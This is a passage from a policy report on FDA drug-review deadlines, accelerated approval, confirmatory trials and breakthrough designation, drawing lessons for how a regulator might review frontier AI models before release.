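Last-minute drugs also had about 70% more safety alerts. The ranges are so wide that the size of the effect is close to unknown, and the result for dosage forms weakened in the larger study. The direction of the effect is better supported, because Carpenter and colleagues tried many other versions of the analysis and never found that last-minute drugs had significantly fewer problems.

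Difficult drugs may take longer to review. If reviewers use all the time they have when an application worries them, drugs approved near the deadline would have more problems even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues dealt with this partly by matching last-minute drugs to similar ones approved at other times, and by comparing them with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before the Act. The last-minute drugs still had more problems. But matching works only on recorded characteristics, which don't include a reviewer's unease about a liver test. The comparison group also mixes quick approvals with ones that ran past the deadline. If difficulty explained everything, the late ones should have had the most problems, but we can't tell from the pooled figures whether they did.

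There is some evidence that rushed reviews leave less time for debate, labeling and outside advice. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications and that they hurried to finish drug labels at the end of reviews. The label gives the dose, the warnings and the patients who should not take the drug. Outside advisory committees help settle these points, and after the Act the FDA consulted them less often before approving a drug. It may have consulted them even less often for last-minute approvals, though that result was significant in only one of two statistical models. If this is how deadlines lead to harm, some drugs that later received boxed warnings deserved approval but went on sale with the wrong instructions. A few more weeks of review could have prevented the harm without delaying the drug for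 long.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that an agency would accept that risk because everyone can see a missed deadline and the penalty is quick and certain, whereas a bad approval may take years to come to light, if it ever does.

### The FDA's own study

FDA officials, again including Nardinelli and Lanthier, returned to the question in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). They studied more than 200 drugs submitted after November 1997 and launched before 2010. Companies withdrew 11 of them for safety reasons, and 30 received new boxed warnings. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory workers, how close a drug's approval came to its target date predicted neither outcome. Drugs with priority review, or with a boxed warning from the start, had more safety problems later.

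Schick and colleagues concluded that reviewers could not have predicted these problems from the data they had. If so, more time would not have helped, and faster review does little harm. However, the study tested only things that are easy to count, such as the number of patients in a trial. A reviewer with another month might notice something else in the full application. The study also included only 11 withdrawals, so it could have missed a fairly large effect.

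Differences in the samples may explain part of the disagreement. The 2012 study includes drugs from 1993 to 1997, when the deadlines were new and the FDA was still adding staff, while Schick and colleagues left those years out. The choice of outcome also matters. Nardinelli and Vernon (2006) argued in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* that withdrawals are a poor measure of safety because they are rare and depend on more than a drug's risks. They preferred boxed warnings, for which the 2012 estimate is smaller and somewhat more precise.

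### Why short reviews can look safer

Downing and colleagues (2017), who were not party to the dispute, counted more kinds of safety event. They followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Healio's *Almost one-third of FDA-approved therapeutics had postmarket safety events* (2017) reports 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, which affected 32% of the drugs. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval, so a study that stopped after three years would have missed most of the affected drugs.

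Downing and colleagues then estimated how the rate of events varied with each feature of the drug and its review, holding the others constant. A ratio of 2 means twice as many events over the same period.

| Feature | Share of the 222 drugs | Ratio of event rates (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval near the deadline | 23.6% | 1.90 (1.19 to 3.05) |
| Accelerated approval | 12.6% | 2.20 (1.15 to 4.21) |
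| Review shorter than 200 days | 24.3% | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.87) |

Biologics also had nearly twice the rate of other drugs, and psychiatric drugs almost four times the rate.

The figures for deadlines and short reviews seem to conflict. Drugs approved near a deadline had almost twice as many safety events, but those reviewed fastest had fewer than half as many. If haste is dangerous, the drugs reviewed fastest should have had the most safety events.

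But the length of a review is a poor measure of how rushed it was. The FDA can approve a drug in under 200 days only if it does so at the first attempt, usually under the 6-month priority target, so the drugs approved that quickly are largely those whose applications raised few questions. A review of 500 days often means that the FDA sent the application back, and the company may have spent many of the extra months preparing its answer. The deadline figure compares drugs by how close the decision came to the target date, whatever that target was.

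A drug can have both a short review and an approval close to its deadline. Suppose reviewers approve a priority drug on day 178 of about 180. The review was short, but they may still have rushed the end of it. Under the statistical model the two ratios multiply, so this drug would have 0.46 × 1.90, or about 0.87 times, the event rate of a drug with a longer review and no deadline close by. The same drug approved on day 120 would have 0.46 times that rate. Both findings can therefore be true if clean applications move quickly and a close deadline adds some risk to any application. Downing and colleagues advised caution and called for research on how the two findings fit together.

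Newer data support the idea that a long review is a sign of a difficult drug. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, published by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues in February 2026, reports results for 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. Among the 260 most recent, drugs reviewed for more than 400 days had their first safety action in roughly a sixth of the time that other drugs did. This association does not mean that careful review makes drugs dangerous.

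The same problem affects older research on review speed. *The Risk We Bear* (Olson, 2008) linked shorter reviews to more serious adverse reactions, but *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) found no such link. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar split between Olson and two other studies, including one by Schick and colleagues. Two selection effects bias the comparison in opposite directions. The FDA speeds up reviews of drugs for grave illnesses, whose patients have more bad outcomes to report, and it also moves quickly on clean applications. A study's result therefore depends on which effect its controls remove.

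Before-and-after studies can't easily separate the Act's effect from other changes over the same years. FDAnews reported on one that found more warnings and withdrawals among drugs launched after the Act (*Study: Speedy FDA Approvals Could Jeopardize Safety*). But over those years doctors and regulators also got better at finding problems, and fewer approvals rested on two pivotal trials. Comparing drugs from the same period by how close they came to their deadline avoids most of this problem, so the deadline studies deserve more weight even though their estimates are rough.

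### The December rush

Reviewers also hurry before dates that are not formal deadlines. Cohen and colleagues found that the FDA makes about 15% of its approvals in December, roughly twice the share of an average month, even though its reporting year ends in September. The figure is 21% across a group of other countries and the European Union. American approvals also rise in the week before Thanksgiving, and approvals in China, Japan and South Korea rise before the Lunar New Year. Cohen and colleagues think officials want to finish pending work before a holiday or the end of the year.

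Drugs approved in December have about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs from the same year. The gap grows in years when more of the approvals fall in December, which suggests that workload matters as well as the time of year. December drugs are no more novel than others, and the result holds after adjusting for market size.

Companies might time their weakest applications to be due for a decision in December. To check, Cohen and colleagues worked out when each American drug would have been due if the FDA had kept to its target. Drugs due in December had no more adverse effects than the rest, so companies don't seem to be timing applications this way. But this result also raises a doubt about the main finding. Drugs due in December should be more likely to get a December decision, so if rushed December decisions caused the harm, that group should show some of it. The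 effect may be too small to detect, since many drugs miss their original date. The drugs officials choose to finish in December may also differ in some way that the data don't record.

These studies cover only drugs that the FDA approved, so they would miss any cases in which a rushed reviewer rejected a good drug or sent back an application that needed only another week. Cohen and colleagues suspect that deadline pressure favours approval, because agencies advertise the number of drugs they approve and nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevented. They could not test this because they had no dates for rejections.

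### Lives gained and lives lost

Even if deadlines cause some harm, the Act may have saved more lives than were lost because of it, since patients got useful drugs sooner. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated the gains and losses. It valued the earlier sales from faster review at $14 billion to $31 billion, counting both companies' profits and the benefit to buyers. At $100,000 per year of life, that equals 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. It then counted all the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the Act and later withdrew for safety reasons, as if the Act had caused all of it. That came to at most 56,000 life-years, or 40% of the lowest estimate of the gain.

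The loss could be higher than its apparent upper limit, because it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with a new boxed warning. Downing and colleagues found 20 times as many boxed warnings as withdrawals. The gain is based on what buyers were willing to pay, so an expensive drug that did little for patients counts as a benefit.

Cohen and colleagues estimated how many deaths the December rush alone causes each year. They started from 77 December approvals a year in the United States and the European Union, and about 1,200 adverse-effect reports for a typical drug approved in another month. If drugs approved in December have 20% more reports, that adds about 18,500 reports a year. Since 7.6% of American reports involve a death, they estimated about 1,400 extra deaths a year. Other assumptions raise the estimate to 9,000. These figures are less certain than they look, because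 each report records only a suspicion that the drug was to blame. They also leave out the patients who benefited from getting the drug earlier, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

The two estimates measure different things. Philipson and colleagues assess the whole Act, including the reviewers it paid for, whereas Cohen and colleagues look at the harm from bunching decisions around particular dates. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. With the same staff and less rigid deadlines, the FDA might have kept most of the benefit and avoided some of the harm.

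### More staff or a fixed date

No study has separated the effect of the added reviewers from the effect of the deadlines, because the FDA received both at once. The evidence of harm comes almost entirely from decisions made just before a deadline, and none of it suggests that hiring people to clear a backlog made drugs less safe. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that he would rather give the agency stable resources than put it under deadline pressure. In spring 2008, the FDA began to follow the deadlines less strictly.

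A deadline can also be flexible. The FDA promises to meet its deadlines for 90% of applications, and it can extend the date when a company sends in major new information. Since 2012, the review period for most new drugs has started only after a 60-day check that the application is complete, which in practice gives reviewers about two more months. Cohen and colleagues suggest that drugs approved in the year-end rush get a second look early in the new year, before they go on sale. They also propose capping each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous eleven months. A cap would make little difference to an AI regulator that sees a few frontier models a year, but the regulator could take a second look at a model before release.

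Monitoring products more closely after approval is a partial remedy. A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to monitor drugs on the market and to require new studies. Doernberg and colleagues found that, among drugs that had a safety action within five years of approval, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8 after the law took effect. Across all the drugs, though, they found no statistically significant change in the time to a first action.

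Under the 1992 bargain, drug companies paid for the reviewers who made faster decisions possible. The exchange proposed for AI is similar, but a developer that files early would give the regulator information and no money to hire staff. The regulator could pay for more reviewers by charging a fee for early filing, as the NRC does for its early meetings.

The FDA's review period for a drug also starts after the trials are over, so a shorter review gives staff less time to read and discuss evidence that already exists. In a deployment review of an AI model, government testers produce much of their evidence during the review itself, so shortening it by a month can leave them without time to run some tests.

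## Accelerated approval of drugs on early evidence

In 1992, the year Congress agreed to deadlines for drug reviews, the FDA began to grant accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on early signs that it works and prove the benefit later. The programme was a response to the AIDS crisis, when the usual trials kept new treatments from people who were dying. It now mainly serves cancer patients. Accelerated approval corresponds to the lower evidence standard, one of the three changes that the proposed AI exchange could include.

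### How a drug gets early approval

The company first chooses a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage. A trial that measures shrinkage may need only months, while one that measures survival has to run until enough patients have died. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* lets the FDA approve a drug that affects a surrogate "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The FDA must also consider how severe and how rare the disease is, and whether patients have other treatments. The company must still meet the ordinary standards of proof, but only for the drug's effect on the surrogate, and it can leave open whether patients live longer or feel better.

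Researchers call a surrogate validated once they have good evidence that changing it changes the outcome. Lowering LDL cholesterol, for example, reliably lowers the risk of heart disease. A correlation between surrogate and outcome isn't enough, as Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) explain in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a white paper for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review. Patients whose tumours shrink may live longer because they had milder cancers to begin with, in which case a drug that shrinks everyone's tumours might not help anyone live longer.

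A surrogate also does not measure the harm a drug does. Suppose a drug slows tumour growth enough to prevent 10 deaths among 100 patients, but its side effects kill 10 others. The scans would show slower tumour growth, but as many patients would die as without the drug.

Regulators often have no validated surrogate endpoint to use. *The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints* (Schuster Bruce, Brhlikova and colleagues, 2019) examined 51 products that went through two fast routes at the European Medicines Agency. Companies had relied on surrogates for 46 of them, and the researchers found no study that validated any of those surrogates. The time saved is also uncertain. The European agency says one of its routes brings approval forward by four years on average, while an American estimate of the time saved by using surrogates in cancer trials is only 11 months.

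When the FDA approves the drug, it sets terms for the confirmatory trial, which can include an enrolment target and a completion date. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2022) reports that the FDA allowed a median of 49 months for 38 drugs. The trial may still not show whether the drug benefits patients, because it may use surrogate endpoints again. Every confirmatory trial did so for 23 of those drugs.

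After the trial, the FDA either converts the accelerated approval to a regular one or seeks to withdraw it. Each decision concerns one use of the drug, called an indication, so a drug can lose its approval for breast cancer and keep it for bowel cancer. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (2025) covers 167 cancer indications approved between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 (61%), after a median of 3.1 years. 31 (19%) had lost their approval, after a median of 3.8 years, and the other 34 had no decision yet.

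### Safety after early approval

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025, the FDA had taken safety action on 36 of them (69.2%). Most of those 36 got new warnings on the label. Of all 52 drugs, six (11.5%) got a new boxed warning and two (3.8%) left the market for safety reasons. The first action came a median of 2.2 years after approval, which means many patients took the drugs before doctors knew about the problem.

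These figures can't show that early approval made the drugs more dangerous, because Mooghali and colleagues had no comparison group of cancer drugs with regular approval. Many cancer drugs are toxic, and the share might have been as high after full trials. Downing and colleagues found about twice the rate of safety events after accelerated approval, but they studied drugs for all diseases. *Expedited approval of cancer drugs without randomized controlled trials* (Shepshelovich and Amir, 2018) provides a closer comparison. Cancer indications approved without a randomised trial, which were also more likely to have accelerated approval, more often needed later label changes for common side effects. They also had more major changes to their warnings, but that difference was not statistically significant.

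One likely reason is that early trials are small. If a side effect affects 1 patient in 200, a trial of 100 patients has a 39% chance of including at least one case, and a trial of 600 has a 95% chance. Early trials also often lack a control group, so doctors who see a case of liver failure can't easily tell whether the drug or the disease caused it.

Mooghali and colleagues also compared drugs by whether the FDA required their confirmatory trials to include safety analyses. Of the 13 drugs with this requirement, 12 (92.3%) later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the 39 (61.5%) without it. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active monitoring finds harms that would otherwise go unnoticed, though the FDA may have ordered the analyses for drugs that already worried it. Another of their results fits the monitoring explanation. The FDA added warnings to 26 of the 33 drugs that it converted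 to regular approval, but to only 3 of the 11 that lost their original indication. The converted drugs are unlikely to have been more dangerous. More patients probably took them, and for longer, which gave doctors more chances to notice side effects.

### Whether the drugs work

The larger risk with weak evidence of benefit is that patients take a drug that does nothing for them. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, studied 46 cancer indications granted accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. For 20 of them (43%), confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. For 19 the trials showed neither, and 7 had no result yet. But the FDA gave 29 of the indications (63%) regular approval, so at least nine received it without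 evidence of either benefit. Another 10 (22%) lost their approval.

Liu and colleagues also looked at the evidence the FDA used in 48 conversions. The FDA relied on longer survival in only 19 (40%), on progression-free survival (the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies) in 21, and on tumour shrinkage in seven. It granted the remaining conversion despite a negative trial. In 30 of the 48 cases, the conversion was for a different indication from the original one, often for patients at an earlier stage of treatment. The trial in those cases may not show whether the drug helps the patients for whom it was first approved.

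Converting an accelerated approval to a regular one removes most of the pressure on the company. Cliff told the American Association for Cancer Research (*Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, 2024) that the FDA then "relinquishes significant leverage", since it becomes harder to get further trials finished on time or to withdraw the drug. Better evidence seldom arrives after conversion. Tibau, Romano and colleagues followed up 77 confirmatory trials in *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (2025). At conversion, 25 (32%) had shown longer survival, and after a median of five years, seven more had shown it.

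Some of the drugs without a proven survival benefit may still lengthen life. When patients in a control group get worse, the trial often lets them switch to the new drug, which narrows the difference in survival between the two groups. Kaltenboeck and colleagues add that some trials are too small to show a difference. Patients may also value a drug that delays symptoms. Tibau and colleagues scored 73 of the trials on a European scale that counts other benefits as well as survival, and only 34 (47%) met its threshold for substantial benefit at conversion to regular approval.

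### Trials that come late

The health department's inspector general reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022) that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 69 of them, no trial was past its original completion date. The other 35 had at least one late trial, and four of these had trials between 5 and nearly 12 years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the 18 drugs with late trials.

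BioPharma Dive mentions some ordinary causes of delay, such as changes in standard treatment, which can make a trial's comparison out of date, and changes in who owns the drug. But early approval also slows the trial directly. Patients who can get the drug from their own doctor have little reason to join a study that might give them something else. The company also has less reason to finish the trial quickly, because it can keep selling the drug in the meantime and may lose the product when the results arrive.

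*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) found that, among 102 cancer indications that converted to full approval, drugs with large benefits converted sooner, while those with low benefit or safety concerns at first approval tended to take longer. It recommends that doctors treat a late trial as a warning sign.

When drugs that don't lengthen survival wait longer for a final decision, they make up a larger share of what patients receive before that decision. The Medicare figures in Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, illustrate this. Of the six breast cancer indications studied, the three that lengthened survival waited an average of 16.3 months for a final decision, while the other three waited an average of 36.4 months. If every drug had gained the same number of patients each month, only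 about 31% of the early patients would have received one that lengthened survival, even though half of the indications showed that benefit.

### Avastin and Makena

Companies usually withdraw a failed drug when the FDA asks them to. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, only three have formally contested a withdrawal.

| Drug and use | Accelerated approval | FDA proposes withdrawal | Withdrawal | Time from proposal |
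|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin, breast cancer | February 2008 | December 2010 | November 2011 | 11 months |
| Makena, premature birth | February 2011 | October 2020 | April 2023 | 30 months |
| Pepaxto, multiple myeloma | February 2021 | July 2023 | February 2024 | 7 months |

The FDA approved bevacizumab (Avastin) for breast cancer that had spread because it slowed the growth of tumours. The women in the first trial hadn't lived longer, and later trials found no survival gain either. Kaltenboeck and colleagues connect this to deaths caused by the treatment, which measuring tumours would not have captured. Genentech, which makes the drug, appealed against the proposed withdrawal, and the FDA held public hearings before it revoked the approval. Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers. Many of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed described the case as the pathway working as intended.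 That is a fair description of the outcome, but patients could still get Avastin as an approved breast cancer treatment for 11 months after the FDA had decided that it shouldn't be one.

Makena was a hormone injection for women who had already had a premature baby. In the trial behind its approval, fewer of the treated women gave birth before 37 weeks, and the FDA took this as a sign that their babies would be healthier. The confirmatory trial finished 64 months late, according to MedPath's *FDA watchdog report reveals one third of accelerated approval drugs lack confirmatory*. The trial found neither healthier babies nor fewer premature births. Unlike Avastin, whose surrogate failed to predict survival, Makena didn't improve the surrogate itself, so the original result was probably a fluke or didn't hold for other groups of women. An advisory committee discussed the findings in 2019. The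 FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, held a hearing in October 2022 and revoked the approval in April 2023, when the drug had been on the market for 12 years.

The late trial caused a longer delay than the dispute that followed it, but 30 months is still a long time to remove a drug that has failed its trial. Wang and colleagues give several reasons why withdrawal is slow. Regulators have to follow due process, companies dispute what the results mean, and doctors and patients may believe the drug is working. A woman who took Makena and had a full-term baby could easily credit the drug, even if she would have carried to term without it.

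The evidence can also be ambiguous. Ocaliva, a liver drug given accelerated approval in 2016, failed its confirmatory trial, but in ordinary medical records, patients who took it did better than untreated patients. In 2024 an advisory committee found the evidence insufficient for full approval. The FDA refused to grant it but left the drug on sale while it considered more data. In 2025, after further safety concerns, the agency asked the company to withdraw Ocaliva, and the company agreed.

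Withdrawals also take up the regulator's staff time. Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer centre, called the Pepaxto case "arduous" and said that such disputes keep reviewers from working on other drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*. Before 2022, the agency mostly avoided the formal withdrawal process and tried to persuade companies in private, according to AgencyIQ's *For the first time, FDA explains how it plans to implement*.

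### What Congress changed in 2022

In December 2022, partly because of the controversy over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which let the FDA require a company to start its confirmatory trial before approval. Until then the FDA could only ask. An FDA official recalls in RAPS's *FDA and industry support fixes* that when a drug met all the other criteria, "we couldn't say no".

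The law lets the FDA require that the trial be under way before it approves a drug. The agency must set the terms of the trial by the day of approval. Companies have to report progress every 180 days, and the FDA publishes the reports. The agency can withdraw approval through a quicker procedure if a trial fails, if the company doesn't pursue it diligently, if other evidence shows that the drug isn't safe or effective, or if the company promotes the drug misleadingly. This procedure still includes a meeting, a written appeal and public comments, and the company can ask for an advisory committee. Makena's withdrawal began too early for the new rules to apply.

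In 2024 the FDA turned down a drug because the confirmatory part of its trial had not begun to enrol patients, according to Premier Research's *Accelerated approval and confirmatory trials*. In guidance from 2025, quoted by Clinical Leader (2026), the agency says that if it requires a confirmatory trial to be under way, it doesn't intend to approve the drug until that has happened. This should speed up conversion to full approval. FDA figures in Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* show that cancer drugs take an average of 3 years to convert if the trial has started by the time of accelerated approval, compared with 4.9 years if it starts afterwards. Some of that gap may exist because companies with strong drugs and plenty of money start their trials early.

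Withdrawals have become more common too. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawn cancer indications between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then. The law can't explain the whole increase, because it began before the law passed. By May 2022, half of all withdrawals in the programme's history had happened since January 2021. In 2021 the FDA's cancer centre also launched its own project to monitor these approvals.

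Failed cancer drugs leave the market sooner than they used to, according to studies of timing. In *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval*, Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025) put the median time to withdrawal at 9.5 years for 1992–2013 and 3.2 years for 2014–2024. They also found that the time to full approval fell from a median of 4.3 years to 2.3, whereas Liu and colleagues found that it rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2017. If Jenei and colleagues grouped the drugs by approval date, recent times will look too short, because a drug approved in 2021 could be in the data only if it was withdrawn or fully approved within about three years.

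Slow cases still happen. On 30 September 2026 the FDA withdrew the accelerated approval of Zepzelca for previously treated small cell lung cancer, as Attobrah (2026) reports in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*. Patients had been receiving the drug since June 2020, and its confirmatory trial failed to show that it helped patients live longer. In the same month Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found from FDA records that many of the studies companies owe after drug and device approvals were behind schedule or overdue. The reform is too recent to judge fully. Companies are typically allowed 49 months for a confirmatory trial, so the trial for a drug approved in January 2023 isn't due until February 2027.

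The law also did little to stop the FDA from approving drugs on weak evidence. In *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), the inspector general examined 24 drugs and had concerns about three. The FDA had approved all three despite doubts among its own reviewers or advisers. For two of them, it had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan. A company that can choose its analysis after seeing the data has much the same advantage as an AI developer that reports only its best test result. The inspector general recommended that the FDA specify when its new council on accelerated approval must give advice on a drug. The FDA declined, and the recommendation lapsed in May 2026.

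The surrogate can also be negotiable. Sarepta's Exondys 51, for a fatal muscle disease, is meant to raise levels of a protein that patients lack. Key FDA staff thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal level before a benefit was reasonably likely. The drug produced less than 1% in trials, but the FDA approved it in 2016. Sarepta missed the deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug.

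### The case for early access

Some patients can't wait three more years for a drug. Accelerated approval gave patients earlier access to the first effective HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. The cancer drug pembrolizumab (Keytruda), which greatly improved long-term survival in advanced melanoma, received accelerated approval for that disease in 2014 and full approval in 2015. Its maker, Merck, says that patients got it about three years sooner than they otherwise would have.

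Naci and colleagues estimated how much patients gained from early access to cancer drugs in Medicare, which covers Americans aged 65 and over. About 179,000 patients received early access to drugs for 90 indications approved between 2012 and 2020, and they gained about 76,000 years of life in total. The average gain was five months per patient, but three of the indications produced 68% of the total. Forty-one produced no gain, and in four, patients lived for less time. The model counted no gain where survival data were missing, so the true number of indications without a gain may be lower. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

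Supporters can reasonably answer that nobody knew in advance which three drugs would matter most, and that a regulator that waited for certainty would have delayed some of them. On this view some failures are expected, and the programme works if it removes them quickly. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, call the programme largely successful because half of the approvals converted, in a median of 3.2 years. To, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway*, found that patients on most of the drugs they studied did better than patients on existing treatments. Both papers come largely from drug companies, the first from Amgen and the second from Genentech. Conversion is a weak measure of success when so many conversions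 rest on surrogates. Patients who receive a new drug outside a trial may also differ from those who don't.

The strongest argument for accelerated approval is based on consent. A person with a few months to live may prefer an uncertain drug to none, and Naci and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for complete information can itself do harm. But patients can give informed consent only if they know how uncertain the drug is, so the FDA now requires the label to describe the uncertainty.

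### What an earlier AI release would gain

Most people waiting for a new frontier model already have a good one. If the regulator cuts a review from 90 days to 45, the public gets the new model's improvements 45 days sooner. That has some value, and it may be worth a great deal of money to the developer, but few users are like a patient with no treatment left. The law on accelerated approval requires officials to consider whether alternatives exist, and an ordinary model release would rarely qualify under that test.

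Some models may be exceptions. A model unusually good at finding software flaws could help defenders repair them before attackers get similar tools, and one that speeds up the search for a vaccine could save lives during an epidemic. The regulator could allow early release of such a model only to people who urgently need it, much as the FDA approves a drug for one indication. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

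The risks also fall on different people. A woman who took Avastin bore most of the risk herself and could discuss it with her doctor. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have used the model, so its early release can't be justified on the grounds that they accepted the risk.

Accelerated approval also mostly postpones proof that a drug works. If it turns out not to work, patients have usually risked side effects for no benefit. Deployment reviews for AI normally assess whether a model is dangerous, not whether it is useful, so a lower evidence standard would postpone proof of safety. The surrogates would be test scores that stand in for how the model behaves when millions of people use it. To validate them, a regulator would have to compare scores with the harm that models later caused. Only a few frontier models are released each year and serious incidents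 are rare, so collecting enough cases could take a long time.

A developer could withdraw an AI model more quickly than a drug can be withdrawn if the model runs only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off. But customers who had built products on the model would object, and the developer might contest the evidence, as the maker of Makena did. The regulator would be in a better position if it had agreed with the developer before release what monitoring the developer would run and which results would force a withdrawal, as the FDA now does with trial terms.

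## Breakthrough therapies and early contact with the regulator

Breakthrough therapy designation gives drug companies early contact with the FDA without formally lowering the evidence standard. Congress created it in 2012, and it is the drug programme closest to the proposed exchange. A company shows promising early results to the FDA, whose senior staff then help it plan the remaining trials.

### What companies show and what they get

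A company is expected to apply for breakthrough designation during or soon after its Phase I or II trials. It needs preliminary evidence from patients that the drug may be substantially better than existing treatments for a serious disease. As Chandra and colleagues explain, this requirement is stricter than that for fast track, which can rest on laboratory data or a theory of how the drug works. The FDA replies within 60 days, according to Nature's *Breakthrough Therapy Designations*, and each designation covers one use of the drug.

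FDA staff then advise the company on which patients to study, what to measure and what to compare the drug with. Companies normally deal with reviewers and their division's managers. For a breakthrough drug, the heads of the FDA's drug centre also discuss the plan, so the company gets final decisions on its trials sooner. The company can also ask the FDA to start reading finished parts of the application before the rest arrives. Nearly all breakthrough drugs also get the six-month priority review, which is a separate programme with its own entry criteria.

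Congress provided no extra money for this work. Chandra and colleagues say that senior officials took time for it from areas such as generic drugs and manufacturing, not from other new drugs.

By the end of 2020, the FDA's drug centre had received 917 requests for breakthrough designation and granted 375 of them (41%). Its centre for biologics granted 10 of 27 requests in fiscal 2025 and denied 13, according to the FDA's *CBER Breakthrough Therapy Designation Requests Received by Fiscal Year*. Kantor and Haga found that breakthrough drugs rose from 11% of new approvals in 2013 to 37% in 2017. Companies face no penalty for a failed request, which encourages them to try. FDA officials and companies say in Citeline's *Unsure About ‘Breakthrough’-Worthiness?* that an informal conversation before a request could reduce refusals.

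The FDA can rescind a designation during development if the drug no longer qualifies, for instance after disappointing later results. It rarely did so at first, but FDA Law Blog's *Through with Breakthrough?* (2022) describes an increase in notices warning companies that they might lose the designation. A failed trial doesn't automatically end a designation, according to Pink Sheet's *Breakthrough Therapies*. When the FDA published draft guidance on rescinding designations in 2022, companies asked for more flexibility, including in some cases where another treatment had become available, as Al-Faruque (2022) reports in *Stakeholders ask FDA to be more flexible on rescinding breakthrough drugs designations*.

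FDA's *CDER Breakthrough Therapy Designations Withdrawn after Granting or Rescinded by Fiscal Year* lists 45 designations rescinded up to September 2024 and 13 withdrawn after the FDA granted them. The 29 rescinded by September 2020 were about 8% of all designations granted by the end of that year.

### How much time the designation saves

Breakthrough drugs might reach patients quickly even without the designation, because the FDA chooses drugs with strong early results. About 72% of those designated between 2013 and 2022 were later approved, according to BioSpace's *Nearly Three Quarters of FDA Breakthrough Designated Drugs Win Approval* (2025). Chandra and colleagues studied 396 new drugs approved from 2006 to 2018, 60 of which had the designation. The designated drugs were also more likely than the rest to be cancer drugs (57% versus 29%) and to have accelerated approval (35% versus 9%).

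To deal with this selection effect, Chandra and colleagues looked for drugs from before July 2012 that would probably have received the designation if it had existed. They matched drugs on disease area, other expedited programmes, boxed warnings at approval and type of company. This gave them 23 earlier drugs to compare with the 60 breakthrough drugs, and 109 to compare with the 167 later drugs that had no designation. They could then measure how development times had changed in each group.

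| Average time from the start of Phase III to the application | Before July 2012 | After July 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough drugs and their earlier matches | 34 months | 33 months | −1 month |
| Other drugs and their earlier matches | 44 months | 58 months | +14 months |

Breakthrough drugs completed this stage hardly faster than the earlier drugs they were matched with, but other drugs had become much slower. Chandra and colleagues assume that breakthrough drugs would have slowed in the same way without the programme. After adjusting for remaining differences between the groups, they estimate that the designation shortened this stage by 23%. In another version of the calculation, they estimate a reduction of 356 days from an average of 1,458.

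The estimate is imprecise. Its 95% range, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 42% shorter to 2% longer. The estimated saving from the start of Phase II is almost the same, with a range of 4% to 38%.

The main weakness is the assumption about what would have happened without the programme. If trials of diabetes drugs grew longer for reasons that didn't affect cancer drugs, for example, the method would overstate how much time the designation saved. Chandra and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for fast track drugs, which also treat serious diseases but don't get the same intensive guidance. They found no similar time saving, which makes it more likely that the guidance mattered.

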